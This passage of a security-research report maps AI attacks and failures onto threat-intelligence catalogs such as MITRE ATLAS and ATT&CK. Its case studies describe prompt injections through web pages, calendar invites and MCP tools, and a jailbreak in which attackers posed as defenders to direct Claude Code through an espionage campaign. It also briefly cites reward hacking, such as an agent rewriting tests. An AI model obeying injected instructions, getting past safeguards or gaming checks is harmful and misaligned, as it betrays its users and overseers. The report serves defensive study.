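# Adapting Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence to Catalog AI Attacks and Failures

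## How cybersecurity records attacks and flaws, and how AI came to borrow the method

Cyber threat intelligence is knowledge about who attacks computer systems, how they do it and what stops them. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as collecting, analyzing and sharing information so that organizations can anticipate, detect and respond to attacks. For example, a bank that finds a strange program on its payroll server can use shared records to find out whether anyone else has seen it, what the intruders usually do next and which defenses might stop them, instead of working this out alone. Since about 2019, researchers and companies have been building similar records for AI systems, which attackers can manipulate in unfamiliar ways and which also fail when nobody is attacking them.

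### Four kinds of record

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behavior. One familiar entry is the email with a malicious attachment. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the catalog began in 2013 as part of a research project on detecting intruders already inside a Windows network. The project needed a common language for attackers and defenders. Most entries come from public reports of real intrusions. MITRE adds some from published research, because attackers often take up new methods quickly.

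Three separate systems cover flaws. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) assigns numbers to vulnerabilities, which are specific flaws in specific products. One example is CVE-2023-34362, a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending large files. Criminals used it to break into many organizations in 2023. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) catalogs weaknesses, the general types of flaw to which vulnerabilities belong. The MOVEit flaw was a case of SQL injection (CWE-89), in which a program passes text typed by a visitor to its database as if it were a command. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easily an attacker can reach it and how much damage would follow. The MOVEit flaw scored 9.8. The score does not measure how likely an attack is.

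Many organizations record incidents using VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. It describes an event by its actor (who did it), action (what they did), asset (what they affected) and attribute (whether the damage was to confidentiality, integrity or availability). Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) uses VERIS to put more than 31,000 incidents from almost a hundred contributors into a common format. Verizon gives the example of an employee who leaves sensitive documents in an airplane's seat pocket. In VERIS terms, the actor is internal, the action is an error, the asset is the documents and the attribute is confidentiality. Verizon defines an incident as any security event that compromises at least one of the three attributes, and a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorized party. AI incident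 databases use "incident" more broadly, to cover many kinds of harm or near-harm.

The remaining kind of record is the mitigation, a defensive measure that a catalog lists against one or more attack techniques. A common example is training staff to recognize fraudulent email. Other security catalogs list defensive measures but do not start from attacks. The largest in common use is probably SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has about 1,000 controls in 20 families.

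### How to read an ATT&CK entry

MITRE presents ATT&CK as a table, or matrix. Each column represents a tactic, the attacker's immediate goal at one stage of an attack, and lists techniques for reaching that goal. MITRE calls the tactic the "why" and the technique the "how". Many techniques have sub-techniques, which describe the same behavior more narrowly.

A booby-trapped email belongs in the Initial Access column, which MITRE describes as "The adversary is trying to get into your network." One technique in that column is Phishing, number T1566, which MITRE's *Phishing* (2020) divides into four sub-techniques. T1566.001 is Spearphishing Attachment, a malicious file sent to a chosen person, company or industry. Below the definition, MITRE lists more than a hundred attacker groups, campaigns and pieces of malware that have used it, and calls each observed use a procedure. One example is the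 2015 attack on Ukraine's electric power system, in which a group called Sandworm Team gained initial access through Microsoft Office files attached to emails.

For defense, the entry lists seven mitigations, including antivirus software (M1049), blocking risky file types (M1021) and user training (M1017). It also describes signs a defender might watch for, such as an email attachment being saved to disk and Word then starting a command-line program, which rarely happens in legitimate use. The entry covers user training in a single sentence, noting that people can learn to spot these emails, and gives no figure for how much training reduces the number that succeed.

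MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 44 mitigations in the current version (v20) of the Enterprise matrix, which covers office networks and cloud services. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have their own matrices. There are far fewer mitigations than techniques, so MITRE has to apply the same broad measures to many techniques. Older sources count 14 tactics because they predate the change recorded in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, which split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

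The columns in ATT&CK can apply in any order, which allows for attackers who skip steps or double back. Lockheed Martin's older Cyber Kill Chain instead has seven ordered steps, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and is meant to let defenders stop an attack by blocking any one of them. ATT&CK is also more detailed, which makes it easier to match a specific defense to a specific behavior.

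The catalog's most basic use is to give techniques common names. Without them, according to Portland State University's *Adversary Models*, one analyst writes "lateral movement" where another writes "network pivot", and nobody can match findings across cases. Common names also let analysts count techniques. Verizon found that the median attacker it studied had sought AI help with 15 different documented techniques, and that under 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed involved techniques with one or no known malware examples. Verizon needed an existing list of techniques to make that comparison.

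Defenders also use ATT&CK to plan detection, by going through the matrix and asking which techniques they would notice, but its record here is more mixed. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 survey of 325 medium and large enterprises in the UK, the US and Australia. In that survey, 81% used ATT&CK, but only 57% found it helpful for finding gaps in their security tools. About 45% said it did not work well with their security products, and 43% had trouble matching events on their systems to the catalog's entries. ATT&CK also does not rank its techniques by importance, because what matters most differs between organizations.

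### Which records need an attacker

The description of each of ATT&CK's 15 tactics begins "The adversary is trying to", so an event without an adversary fits none of them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research program, encountered this limit when it linked VERIS to ATT&CK so that analysts could move between the two. It found counterparts for malware, hacking and social deception, but left the VERIS categories Error and Environmental unmapped because ATT&CK does not cover unintentional mistakes or natural disasters.

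Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) shows that VERIS itself covers actors whether or not they are malicious, and actions whether or not they are intentional. Its error category includes anything done, or left undone, incorrectly or inadvertently, from a misconfigured server to a programming mistake. Errors are common in the data. In healthcare, miscellaneous errors have been among the top breach patterns for as long as Verizon has kept track.

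A weakness can be classified under CWE even if no one has attacked it. A program that mishandles untrusted input has that weakness from the day its author writes it. A flaw can also receive a CVE number before anyone has exploited it, though the reason for recording it is that someone could.

ATT&CK includes a mitigation only if it counters a technique in the catalog, whereas SP 800-53 can include a control that isn't tied to any technique. ATT&CK would therefore exclude a safeguard meant only to prevent accidents. An AI catalog that copies ATT&CK's structure also copies this restriction.

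### The AI terms

A model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from training on data. The most familiar models are the large language models behind chatbots. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to finish a job, for example by searching the web, editing files and sending messages.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction for any AI assistant reading it to forward the user's email to a stranger. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. Usage varies, and Ee and colleagues count both as prompt injection. They also note that these attacks are unusual compared with ordinary hacking because the attacker can often use the same public interface as any customer.

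Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. In one experiment on a system that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin, researchers added malicious records at a rate of 8% and changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) illustrates data poisoning with this experiment and with Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned from hostile users on Twitter.

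Reward hacking is when a system scores well on the measure of a task without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding agent told to make all the tests pass might rewrite the tests. The agent has exploited a gap between what its designers measured and what they wanted, without anyone attacking the system.

### How the method reached AI

By 2019 there was too much research on attacking machine learning for practitioners to follow, let alone lawyers and policymakers. Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and Harvard, counted more than 200 papers in two years. They compiled the known failures into one list, with 11 that an attacker causes on purpose, such as data poisoning, and six that arise without an attacker, such as reward hacking.

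"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" was written to give programmers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary, and to change how engineers worked. Developers and lawyers who saw drafts often translated a machine-learning failure into a traditional attack such as data theft. That translation tends to mislead because, by the paper's count, seven of the 11 deliberate attacks involve no unauthorized access in the usual technical sense. For example, someone who copies a model by asking it thousands of questions has logged in properly and used the service as offered.

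The list had some practical effect, at least at Microsoft, where it gave engineers a guide for identifying threats to their machine-learning systems before release and gave incident responders a standard way to classify reported flaws. A companion document rated the severity of the new flaws alongside ordinary software bugs, much as CVSS does for published vulnerabilities. The list included no technical mitigations, on the ground that defenses depend on the situation.

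*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) states that the listed failure modes are best understood as candidates for new CWE entries because they concern general kinds of things that can go wrong. AI had no counterpart to ATT&CK until October 2020, when Microsoft, MITRE and other organizations released a first version, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which set out attacks on machine learning in ATT&CK's columns. MITRE developed it into ATLAS, its catalog of attacks on AI systems. The developers hoped to reach network defenders who had little reason to read machine-learning papers. MITRE's stated aim for ATLAS, which Ee and colleagues quote, was to raise awareness of the threats and "present them in a way familiar to security researchers".

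Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed borrowing more widely from cybersecurity for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They completed the proposal in October 2023 and posted it to a research archive in August 2024. They started from defense in depth, the principle that protection should not depend on any single layer, and argued that cybersecurity offers three ways to check whether the layers leave gaps.

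A functional approach starts with the activities that any organization must carry out, such as governance or protection against insiders, and assesses whether each achieves its purpose. The authors recommended starting here because NIST had already published a framework for managing AI risk that developers could build on. They wanted a detailed catalog of controls to go with it, since AI had no equivalent of SP 800-53. Good governance helps even against dangers that nobody has foreseen, but the functional approach gives little help in choosing what to do first or judging which threats the activities cover.

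The lifecycle approach assigns safety work to each phase of building and running a model. It was intended to shift this work earlier, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data instead of trying to stop a finished model from repeating it. The approach can miss work that belongs to no single phase, and it focuses an organization on its own activities when outsiders may be using its model in unexpected ways.

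ATT&CK and ATLAS belong to the threat-based approach, which looks at a system from the attacker's side. Ee and colleagues valued this approach because a defense that seems reasonable to its builder may fail against someone looking for its weaknesses. They proposed giving ATLAS columns that AI developers would recognize, such as "Compromise Training Pipeline" and "Bypass Guardrails". They also wanted ATLAS to cover attacks that use AI against other targets, as well as attacks on AI. They saw a risk in publishing this information and suggested that the owners of such a database consider restricting access.

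They also acknowledged that a threat-based catalog is little use against harms that have no particular malicious actor behind them, such as mass unemployment and the spread of misinformation. They allowed that the attacker might itself be an AI system pursuing long-term goals. That broadens the idea of an adversary considerably, but the catalog still requires one. Drawing on the survey of ATT&CK users, they warned that a list of attacks may not help organizations plan their defenses unless someone also records which defenses counter which attacks.

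To demonstrate the method, they checked the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 against the functional and lifecycle approaches. They found significant room for further commitments on governance, on pre-release reviews that depend on risk assessment results, and on monitoring and incident response after release, all of which are gaps that can be found without an attacker.

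## Techniques: how MITRE ATLAS catalogs attacks on AI systems

ATLAS techniques follow the ATT&CK pattern. Each is grouped under an attacker's goal and has its own number and a description, usually phrased as something adversaries "may" do. The full catalog is in MITRE's data file *ATLAS* (2026). The July 2026 version contains 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques, 37 mitigations and 68 case studies.

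In a typical technique, Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002), attackers search public sources for models, training data and configuration files like those their target uses. These can help them build a stand-in for the target's model and practice attacks on it. The entry has separate sub-techniques for datasets and models. Its platform labels show that it applies to predictive AI (systems that classify or score things, such as spam filters), generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and agentic AI. A fourth label, Enterprise, appears on techniques such as Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000), in which the attacker reads a company's published research to learn how it uses AI.

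### Sixteen columns, two of them specific to AI

Fourteen of the 16 tactics point to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The two without one are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

| Order | Tactic | The attacker's immediate goal | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Learn about the AI system in order to plan | 8 |
| 2 | Resource Development | Get or build what the attack needs | 10 |
| 3 | Initial Access | Get into the AI system | 7 |
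| 4 | **AI Model Access** | Get some level of access to the model | 4 |
| 5 | Execution | Run malicious code | 6 |
| 6 | Persistence | Keep a foothold | 9 |
| 7 | Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | 4 |
| 8 | Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | 15 |
| 9 | Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | 7 |
| 10 | Discovery | Work out the AI environment from inside | 9 |
| 11 | Lateral Movement | Move to other systems | 3 |
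| 12 | Collection | Gather data worth having | 4 |
| 13 | **AI Attack Staging** | Tailor the attack to the target model | 6 |
| 14 | Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems | 4 |
| 15 | Exfiltration | Get data out | 6 |
| 16 | Impact | Manipulate, disrupt or destroy | 9 |

AI Model Access ranges from complete knowledge of the model's internals to only being able to change the physical scene that a camera or sensor records. Many attackers fall between these extremes and use a product that contains a model. AI Attack Staging covers preparation aimed at a particular model, such as training a substitute model, poisoning the target or crafting inputs that cause it to make errors. Attackers can do some of this on their own machines, where the defender cannot see it.

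Only ten of the 101 techniques are in these two columns. The rest are in columns taken from ATT&CK, so the catalog mostly describes attacks on AI as ordinary intrusions with unusual steps.

The columns that ATLAS inherited from ATT&CK do not always fit the techniques listed in them. MITRE defines Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, which suits malware that fools an AI virus scanner. But the column now also includes techniques that deceive people, such as inflating a malicious tool's download count to make the tool look popular. The July file also keeps Defense Evasion as a single column, although ATT&CK had split its own in April.

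Eight techniques appear in more than one column, so the counts in the table add up to 111. Evading an AI model (AML.T0015) appears in three. Fraudsters used it for Initial Access when they fooled a face-recognition check to enter a Chinese tax system. Researchers used it for Defense Evasion when they got malware past Cylance's AI virus scanner. Another group used it for Impact when they made online translation services produce vulgar output. A defender would have to look for the same technique in a different place each time.

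### Case studies as ordered steps

Each case study is a sequence of steps. For each step, MITRE records the technique, the tactic it served in that case, a sentence or two on what happened, and which step came next. The case study on the poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay has four steps, given here with their tactics in parentheses. Users could reach Tay by sending it messages (AI Model Access). Tay learned from those messages, so users could add to its training data (Initial Access). They skewed that data with a "repeat after me" command (Persistence), and Tay began repeating abuse to people who had not provoked it (Impact).

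A more recent incident involved Postmark, a service that sends email on behalf of businesses. Agents can use such a service through an MCP server, a small program that connects an agent to an outside tool using a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In September 2025 somebody used a fake Postmark server to steal its users' email. MITRE recorded this as AML.CS0053. Using the column definitions, and MITRE's handling of a similar case, the events can be read as follows:

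1. **Resource Development.** The attacker registered the name `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public registry of software packages, and published working versions of the tool under it.
2. **Defense Evasion.** The tool behaved properly until it had passed 1,000 downloads a week. By then it looked established.
3. **Initial Access.** The attacker uploaded a malicious version, and users installed it as a routine upgrade. ATLAS treats this as a supply-chain compromise, meaning an attack through something the victim obtains from a supplier.
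4. **Persistence.** The altered tool stayed installed and ran whenever an agent sent an email.
5. **Exfiltration.** The new version added the attacker's address to the BCC line of every message, so the attacker received a copy of each one.

This case needs neither of the AI-specific columns. The attacker never touched a model, and the agents did what their users asked. Ordinary program code carried out the theft, which would have worked just as well against a person using the tool by hand. But when an agent uses the tool, a person may never look at the outgoing message. A catalog limited to attacks on models would have left this case out, even though anyone running agents would want to know about it.

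### How fast the catalog has grown

When the ATLAS website opened in June 2021, 14 of its 16 tactics were imported from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). ATLAS again has 16 tactics today, but the set has changed. The current file gives creation dates of January 2022 or earlier for 12 tactics, October 2023 for Privilege Escalation and Credential Access, April 2024 for Command and Control, and October 2025 for Lateral Movement. MITRE seems to have removed some of the imported tactics, then restored some of those when they were needed to describe cases.

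| | June 2021 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 30 | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 17 | 46 | 77 |
| Mitigations | not given | 26 | 37 |
| Case studies | 13 | 33 | 68 |

Techniques involving AI agents account for much of the recent growth in ATLAS. In September 2025, MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to add 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents. One was planting false information in an agent's memory. Another was a prompt injection that stays dormant until something triggers it. Researchers at SafeBreach demonstrated a dormant injection on Google's Gemini assistant by hiding instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the title was added to the conversation, and a later reply such as "Thanks" triggered the instructions.

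Companies that defend their own systems supply some of the material in ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 of them, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, and credit the collaboration with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. ATLAS also moved to monthly releases during the collaboration.

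### Three levels of maturity

Since September 2025 ATLAS has given each technique a maturity level, based on the evidence that somebody has used it. MITRE defines three:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has been effective in a red-team exercise (an authorized mock attack) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

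A technique's level reflects the evidence recorded for it, not how difficult the technique is. Searching journals and conference proceedings for a target's research is easy, but it is rated only Feasible. The same search in online archives of unpublished papers is rated Demonstrated because a case study records researchers doing it. A sub-technique can also rank below its parent. For example, Acquire Public AI Artifacts is Realized, while its sub-technique for datasets is Demonstrated.

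As worded, the two lower levels require that the technique worked, while the top level requires only that an attacker used it. One incident is enough, so the top level doesn't indicate how often attackers use the technique. A security team can reasonably use a technique's level to decide what to read first, and Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter on the website for that purpose, but the level is a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

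### Most of the case studies are exercises

MITRE labels each case study either Incident or Exercise. Of the 68, 18 are incidents and 50 are exercises, nearly all by security researchers. The share of incidents has fallen from ten of the first 33 cases to eight of the 35 added since September 2025, and to four of the most recent 21.

Those last four are the Postmark theft, a destructive prompt that an attacker slipped into a public release of Amazon's coding assistant, a group that sold ways around the safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and campaigns to copy the abilities of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said three Chinese AI companies ran the campaigns, using about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries.

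At least 20 of the 50 exercises involve prompt injection, but none of the 18 incident summaries describes an attacker who hid instructions in outside content and got a victim's AI assistant to follow them. Two of the incidents contain a hostile prompt, and neither prompt worked. One was in Skynet, a malware prototype that included an instruction for any AI scanner to report that it had found no malware. The instruction failed against the models that Check Point Research tested. The other was in the Amazon case, where a syntax error stopped the code from running.

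The successful incidents tend to be cruder. The Chinese tax fraudsters bought face photos on a black market, used software to turn them into videos of blinking faces, and fed the videos to the face-recognition check through a fake phone camera. They collected $77 million. A man in the United States defeated an identity check by wearing the same wig in his selfie as in the photo on his forged license, and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. Other attackers stole passwords to AI services or took over computing clusters that their owners had left open to the internet.

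Prompt injection may cause harm that goes unreported, because victims may not notice it and companies that do have little reason to publicize it. It fills the most pages in the file, but that isn't evidence that it is the most common attack on AI.

The labels "incident" and "exercise" also need care. One of the 18 incidents is the exposure of source code at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, but it was researchers who got in, and the last two steps in the entry describe what an adversary could have done next. One of the exercises involved 16 real users who installed a booby-trapped add-on without knowing it was a test. The Amazon entry contradicts itself. According to its summary, the code failed to run, but in its final step the prompt causes the agent to delete files and cloud resources. Someone who counts steps to find out which techniques attackers use would include that deletion,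 even though it never happened.

### Whether to list an attack before anyone has suffered it

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". ATLAS relies less on such observations, and the larger part of it comes from demonstrations. ATT&CK also takes some techniques from published research, so the difference is one of degree.

There is a good argument for cataloging attacks that have no known victims. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's internal data, even if the recipient never opened the message. The attack got past several protections, including one designed to stop prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. A catalog limited to attacks with known victims would have left this one out, and other companies building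 similar assistants would have had one less chance to learn from it.

Listing attacks early should also give defenders time to prepare, though ATLAS has not always done so. In April 2025, Invariant Labs showed that an MCP tool's description could hide instructions telling an agent to read password files and pass along their contents. The Postmark theft came five months later, also through an MCP tool, though the attacker changed the tool's code instead of injecting a prompt. MITRE added both cases to ATLAS on March 31, 2026, six months after the theft, so the early warning that agent tools were a way in came from the research rather than from ATLAS.

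The main objection to relying on demonstrations is that they reflect what researchers choose to study, so even excellent work can be an unrepresentative sample. A new attack on a famous product is more publishable than another case of a stolen password, and many of the researchers work for companies that sell security products. Five of the 50 demonstrations come from a single security blog, Embrace the Red.

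Demonstrations also go out of date quickly. Google fixed the flaw in its Bard chatbot that one exercise relied on, and Microsoft fixed the flaw behind an attack on customer-service agents, so the specific prompts stopped working. MITRE notes in the Microsoft case that other prompts may still succeed, which is a fair reason to keep the technique in the catalog. But readers have to test the current product to know whether it is vulnerable.

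On balance, it seems better to list demonstrated attacks than to leave them out, provided that readers can tell them apart from observed ones. The maturity levels make this distinction reasonably well for techniques. The individual steps of a case study have no equivalent, and those that happened appear in the same format as those that merely could have happened.

### OpenClaw as a test of speed

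OpenClaw, first called ClawdBot, is a personal AI assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through ordinary chat apps. It can run commands on the computer and connect to the owner's accounts. In early 2026 researchers published a string of attacks on it, four of which became ATLAS case studies:

- **January 25.** Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet, some with no login. They contained keys to the owners' other accounts.
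- **January 26.** O'Reilly published a booby-trapped "skill", an add-on that teaches the agent a new task, and used a script to inflate its download count. Sixteen users ran it within eight hours.
- **February 1.** The security company DepthFirst showed that clicking one malicious link could give an attacker control of the victim's computer.
- **February 3.** Another company, HiddenLayer, showed that a web page could take over the agent and leave it waiting for further orders.

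MITRE added all four on February 6, three to 12 days after they happened. Three days later, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced an investigation that had mapped the attacks and identified "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". A chokepoint is a step that many attacks require, so blocking it should stop several at once.

The HiddenLayer case shows how detailed the format can be. Its 18 steps begin with the researchers reading OpenClaw's public code to learn which markers separate the user's messages from tool results. They put imitation markers on a web page, so that when the victim asked for a summary, the agent treated part of the page as a request from the user. The agent then downloaded and ran a script that added instructions to a file OpenClaw loads at the start of every conversation. From then on, whenever the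 victim said hello, the agent fetched tasks from the researchers' server and carried them out.

This was very fast compared with the rest of the catalog. The Amazon case took six months to appear, and the leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot took more than a year. The case of the group that sold ways around Azure's safeguards dates from December 2024 and entered the catalog in June 2026.

Sundar refers to OpenClaw "incidents" and to what adversaries rely on, but all four case studies are labeled "Exercise", so the analysis rests on less evidence than the announcement suggests. No technique appears in all four, though prompt injection and misuse of the agent's tools each appear in three. The case without prompt injection used a malicious link, and a defender who concentrated on prompt injection would have missed it. The attack exploited a conventional flaw in the control panel to steal a login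 token, then switched off the agent's confirmation prompts and its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain its commands.

Some of the coding also looks hasty. In the first case, O'Reilly typed commands directly into the agent's chat window, but MITRE coded the step as indirect prompt injection, which means instructions planted in outside content. MITRE classifies getting the agent to run a command as Privilege Escalation in two of the cases and as Execution in the HiddenLayer case. Small errors like these matter if the purpose is to find chokepoints by comparing steps. MITRE does revise these records. It updated the booby-trapped skill's entry as late as July 31, but it has not changed the entry for the exposed control panels since the day it appeared.

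### How complete the list is

The growth of a catalog gives a rough estimate of how many attacks it was missing, which can't be counted directly. ATLAS listed 66 techniques in September 2025 and 101 in July 2026, so an organization that checked its defenses against the whole earlier list covered about two-thirds as many entries as the later one contains. The true gap may be smaller, since some additions probably just describe more precisely what an older entry already covered, or larger, since the July 2026 list is surely not final.

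The catalog can also lack whole columns. In March 2025 MITRE added a case study of Morris II, an experimental worm that spreads from one AI email assistant to the next by making each of them copy the worm's instructions into new messages. The catalog had no column for this kind of spread, called Lateral Movement, until seven months later.

ATLAS is also no longer the only catalog to check for AI attacks. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, along with a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems, according to MITRE. ATLAS has meanwhile added cases in which attackers use AI rather than target it, as Ee and colleagues had asked in 2023. One is LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model to write its commands while it runs, which Ukrainian authorities attributed to the Russian state-backed group APT28. The two catalogs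 now overlap, and a team that wants full coverage has to read both.

### Sorting by the attacker's knowledge instead

NIST's draft taxonomy of November 2026 sorts attacks on AI by the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model, and the stage of the model's life cycle when the attack happens. ATLAS divides the attack on Tay into four steps, whereas NIST's scheme classifies the whole attack as an attempt by people who knew almost nothing about the model's internals to corrupt its behavior while it was still learning.

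How well a defense performs in testing depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A malware detector that withstands someone who can only submit files and see the verdict may fail against someone who knows how it works. In a case between these two, Kaspersky's researchers knew which features of a file their company's detector examined but could not see inside the model, and most of their altered malware still evaded the detector. ATLAS records what they knew in the text of the case study. The AI Model Access column partly covers this information, but there is no field for the attacker's knowledge, so a researcher cannot easily find every attack that works without inside information.

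People building a model need to know whether to act while collecting data, during training or after release. ATLAS records this life-cycle stage for mitigations but not for attacks.

The ATLAS arrangement is much more practical for an investigator. Someone looking into the Postmark theft needs to know how the tool arrived, what it did next and where the data went, in that order. A scheme built around models would help little, because what the attacker knew about the model made no difference. Teams can also use the ATLAS order to rehearse an attack. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that replay a prompt injection against an organization's own chatbot, with a choice of models, so that defenders can see how far the attack gets.

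## Whether a list of techniques can describe an attack run by an AI agent

Attackers also use AI to break into ordinary computer systems, and analysts mostly record those intrusions as lists of ATT&CK techniques. When a person chooses every technique, analysts can infer something about that person's skill and intentions from the list, but they may learn much less from it when an AI agent chooses and carries out the steps.

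The best-known case is a September 2025 espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and MITRE considers likely linked to China. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

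MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* breaks the operation into techniques. Claude Code scanned the targets' networks and wrote a custom exploit for a flaw in a public-facing application. Once inside, it mapped the internal network, pulled login credentials from configuration files, tested them on other devices and created a backdoor account. It searched databases for sensitive information and wrote a report on what it had collected. A person reviewed the report and approved exfiltrating the data.

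### A year of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined how attackers in general use such a model. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to map. They summarized each account's activity and matched the behavior in the summary to entries in ATT&CK v18, then the current version.

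This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in v18. Verizon's median of 15 techniques per attacker came from 11 months of the same data, and the median over the full year was 16. The observations average about 17 per account, so an observation seems to mean that an account used a technique at least once.

| What attackers used Claude for | ATT&CK entry | Share of accounts |
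|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | T1587.001 | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | T1027 | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | T1005 | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defenses | T1562 | 54.9% |
| Moving to other machines on the network | Lateral Movement (a tactic) | 6.5% |

Most attackers used the model to prepare attacks, and few used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. Some techniques common in real intrusions, such as tampering with cloud infrastructure, were relatively rare in the data.

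### A score that adds instead of multiplying

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). The score combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact.

Traditional formulas calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, but Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve attention. They give two cases in which multiplying would hide such an account. In one, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. The user has no malicious intent, but the model has still produced something dangerous. In the other, someone uses Claude to build working malware, and there is no sign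 yet that anyone has deployed it. The impact so far is zero, but this is the stage at which a defender would most like to know about the malware.

Suppose that each part runs from 0 to 1 and counts equally, and that the accidental exploit scores 0 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.9 for impact. Multiplying these invented scores gives 0, while averaging them gives 0.6, or 60 out of 100.

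The authors accept that the result measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether the attack will work. Another drawback of adding is that very different cases can get the same score. With the same invented weights, a state-backed spy who did serious damage with no real help from the model would also score 60.

### What a complete mapping left out

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, more than the median account, but dozens of medium-risk actors had comparable profiles and several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques. Across all accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation in scores.

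The number of techniques actors used did not clearly reflect their skill either. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

According to the study, GTG-1002 stood out because of the system it had built around Claude. The group ran Claude Code on a computer with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and connected it to other open-source tools through MCP servers. Claude could then run a command, read the result and decide what to do next, across many stages of an attack. ATT&CK had no entry for any of this, even though all 13,873 observations in the study fitted somewhere in ATT&CK.

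Both things can be true because an analyst reading a summary looks for behavior that resembles an entry in the catalog. A network scan resembles one, so the analyst records it as an observation. The choice to scan one network before another, or to try stolen passwords next, resembles no entry, so the analyst never records it and it can't later be counted as an observation that failed to map. A complete list of techniques therefore would not show whether an AI agent was directing the attack.

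Matching every step of an attack to a technique is therefore weak evidence that the vocabulary is adequate. A more informative test would be to give analysts two lists of techniques, one from an intrusion by an agent and one from an intrusion by people, and see whether they could tell which was which.

MITRE's own record of the campaign has the same gap. Its summary mentions "minimal human involvement", but none of its 26 technique entries describes an agent directing the whole operation. The closest is probably Automated Collection (T1119), which MITRE applied because Claude gathered data without human direction. That label would also apply to a script that copies new files every hour.

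The two mappings also differ on ordinary techniques. Guru and colleagues single out three that MITRE's list lacks: logging in to other machines over SSH (a standard tool for remote access), exploiting remote services, and archiving collected data. The first two belong to the Lateral Movement column. MITRE lists no techniques from that column, although its summary of the campaign mentions lateral movement. The difference may be because MITRE worked from published reports, while Anthropic could see the activity itself.

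This omission matters because lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk actor in the study. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged a score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. The list of techniques therefore gave some information about risk, though which techniques appeared mattered much more than how many. The authors expect even this signal to fade as less skilled attackers start using models inside networks too.

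### How well the finding holds up

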